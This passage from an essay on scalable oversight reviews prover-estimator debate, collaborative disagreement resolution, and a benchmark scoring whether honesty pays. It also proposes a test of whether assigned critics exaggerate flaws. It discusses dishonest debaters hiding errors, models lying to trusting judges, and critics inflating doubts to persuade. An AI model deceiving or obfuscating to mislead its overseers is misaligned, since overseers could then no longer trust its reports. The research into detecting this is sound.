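*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic's objections with probabilities. It addresses a different problem, in which a dishonest debater hides an error where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime. She divides its possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. A quick test may show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. In the original kind of debate, he has to pick one, and he will probably pick wrongly.

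In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely a given answer is to be true. Alice earns a small reward that grows with the probability Bob gives her answer.
2. Alice declares Bob's estimate too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
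4. The software draws a random set of true and false subclaims from Bob's estimates and works out whether the larger claim would hold. Alice gains on average, at Bob's expense, if his earlier estimate was off in the direction she named. She loses if it was off in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's estimate for it. The stakes rise with each round.
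6. In the last round, the software compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement.

Say Bob gives a program a 90% chance of being correct, and then gives each of two functions an independent 50% chance of working. If the program needs both functions, his later estimates imply only a 25% chance that it is correct. If Alice had declared the 90% too high, she would earn 0.65 times the stake on average.

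The same mechanism penalises inflated doubt. If Bob says a sound program is 90% likely to be broken, Alice can say that his estimate of its soundness is too low. Bob then has to stay just as pessimistic about the program's parts in each round, until a human looks at one of them and he loses. He isn't assigned a side on the answer itself, so he can say that a good program is very likely to be sound without being penalised.

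Bob can also handle the hidden factor without finding it. He says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each. Whichever range Alice picks, his estimate is unlikely to be far off, so she gains little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an estimator can beat a dishonest prover using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can beat any estimator, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its subclaims can add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. A claim that most studies support a drug is fairly stable when two-thirds of them do. A proof with a hundred necessary steps is not stable, because a 1% doubt about each step could add up to near certainty that the proof fails somewhere. The protocol can't distinguish such a proof from a dishonest argument of the same form, so the honest prover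 loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false alarms for the sake of safety, and suggest machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

The guarantees have practical limits. The bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The training signal also weakens with every round. If doubts can multiply by four at each level, a debate with five levels needs on the order of a thousand runs before the signal is useful. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke the main theorem, and three researchers who later joined as authors repaired it. Buhl and colleagues add that Alice could use a word in different senses in different subclaims. Prover-estimator debate lacks the cross-examination that would catch this.

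The paper contains no experiments with language models. For people who want to run some, it recommends giving the debaters different jobs, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces a well-prepared opponent.

### Letting both sides change their minds

A developer could also stop making the models compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes Disagreement Resolution, in which two models that have given different answers look for the point on which their disagreement depends. At each turn, either model may adopt the other's answer. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives a verdict.

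The test of Disagreement Resolution used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right at first. In the comparison debates, each model defended its own first answer and couldn't switch. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate. Neither format assigned sides, so the experiment tests the effect of letting models change position more than the effect of partisanship.

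For one of the two pairs of models (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), the benefit of the collaborative format depended on how well the judges did unaided. Compared with debate, it raised the accuracy of the weakest group of judges by 6.3 percentage points, but lowered that of the two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from a conflict, while weaker ones find it easier to check a consensus.

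It isn't clear that the judges checked anything. When the two models agreed, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore offered almost no protection when both models had settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. GPT-4o changed its answer especially often, moving from wrong to right in 50% of its recorded decisions and from right to wrong in 36%. The first answer of the better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the full procedure, although a real judge may not know which model is better.

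Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith. Debate is supposed to work without that assumption, so their format is better suited to finding honest mistakes than to checking a model that might be deceptive. A protocol might catch some agreement traps by recording the original disagreement and having a judge or a neutral critic examine some of the answers that a model abandoned.

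### Measuring whether honesty pays

Judge accuracy can make a protocol look better than it is. Suppose a judge believes whatever an AI chooses to tell them. If the AI is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, but the AI would be just as successful if it started lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. In its simplest form, their "agent score difference" is

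log(belief when the AI argues for the true answer) − log(belief when it argues for the false one)

where "belief" is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI is defending. If a truthful AI gets 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference is 0.29. The trusting judge in the example gives both the same belief, so the protocol scores zero.

The experiment used a variant of the Brier score equal to twice the gap between the two beliefs. On 100 school mathematics problems with one weak judge, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a gap of about 70 percentage points. The judge alone scored 1.24, and a single argument with no opponent scored 1.23. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, apparently because the consultant could mislead the judge by answering its questions. Giving debaters four turns instead of two made no significant difference, which is mild evidence against long exchanges,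 though school mathematics may not need them.

The benchmark covers debaters who argue for answers. A developer could adapt it to critics by comparing the reward for clearing a sound answer with the reward for inventing a flaw in it, and separately comparing the rewards for honest and dishonest assessments of flawed answers. If the results were averaged, a protocol could appear to reward honesty overall even though it rewards dishonesty about sound answers.

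### A test a developer could run

To find out whether assigning a side is worthwhile for a particular model, a developer can have the same critic review the same answers under different instructions. The answers should be ones whose quality the developer can establish, such as programs with thorough hidden tests, and about half should be sound. A fresh copy of the critic reviews each answer in three ways:

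- It decides for itself whether the answer is flawed.
- It decides for itself, but reports every doubt, however small.
- It argues that the answer is wrong.

The instruction to report every doubt separates the effect of being assigned a side from the effect of a lower threshold for reporting flaws. All three versions use the same form, which asks for each alleged flaw's location, an input that triggers it, its probability and its severity. A critic that finds no flaws lists the checks it made, so that approving an answer takes as much work as attacking it. Each critic also gives a private probability that the judge won't see. An assigned critic whose public and private probabilities are both too high has probably persuaded itself, while one whose public probability alone is too high is exaggerating for the judge.

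The developer then runs the alleged failures. Inflation would show up as more false claims about sound programs under the order to attack than under the order to report every doubt, or as higher stated probabilities and severities for claims of the same quality. The number of answers matters. About 200 sound answers per condition would usually be enough to detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20%, but detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take nearly 4,000. (Reviewing the same answers in every condition should reduce both numbers somewhat.)

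Next, the developer gives the critiques to fresh copies of one judge, with and without a reply from the proposer, and tells each copy what instructions the critic had. The developer counts the misses and false alarms in the final verdicts, adjusts both counts to the share of flawed answers expected in real use, and multiplies the misses by M and the false alarms by F. Suppose that in 1,000 answers, the assigned critic leads the judge to catch ten more flawed programs than the better of the two free critics does, but also to reject 30 more sound ones. Assigning the side is then better only if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

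The developer can use the same data to calculate how often the judge accepts false objections and how often it rejects true ones. The developer needs these rates to set a penalty. They apply only to the critic and judge as tested, so the developer should repeat the test after further training, with new answers that neither model has seen.
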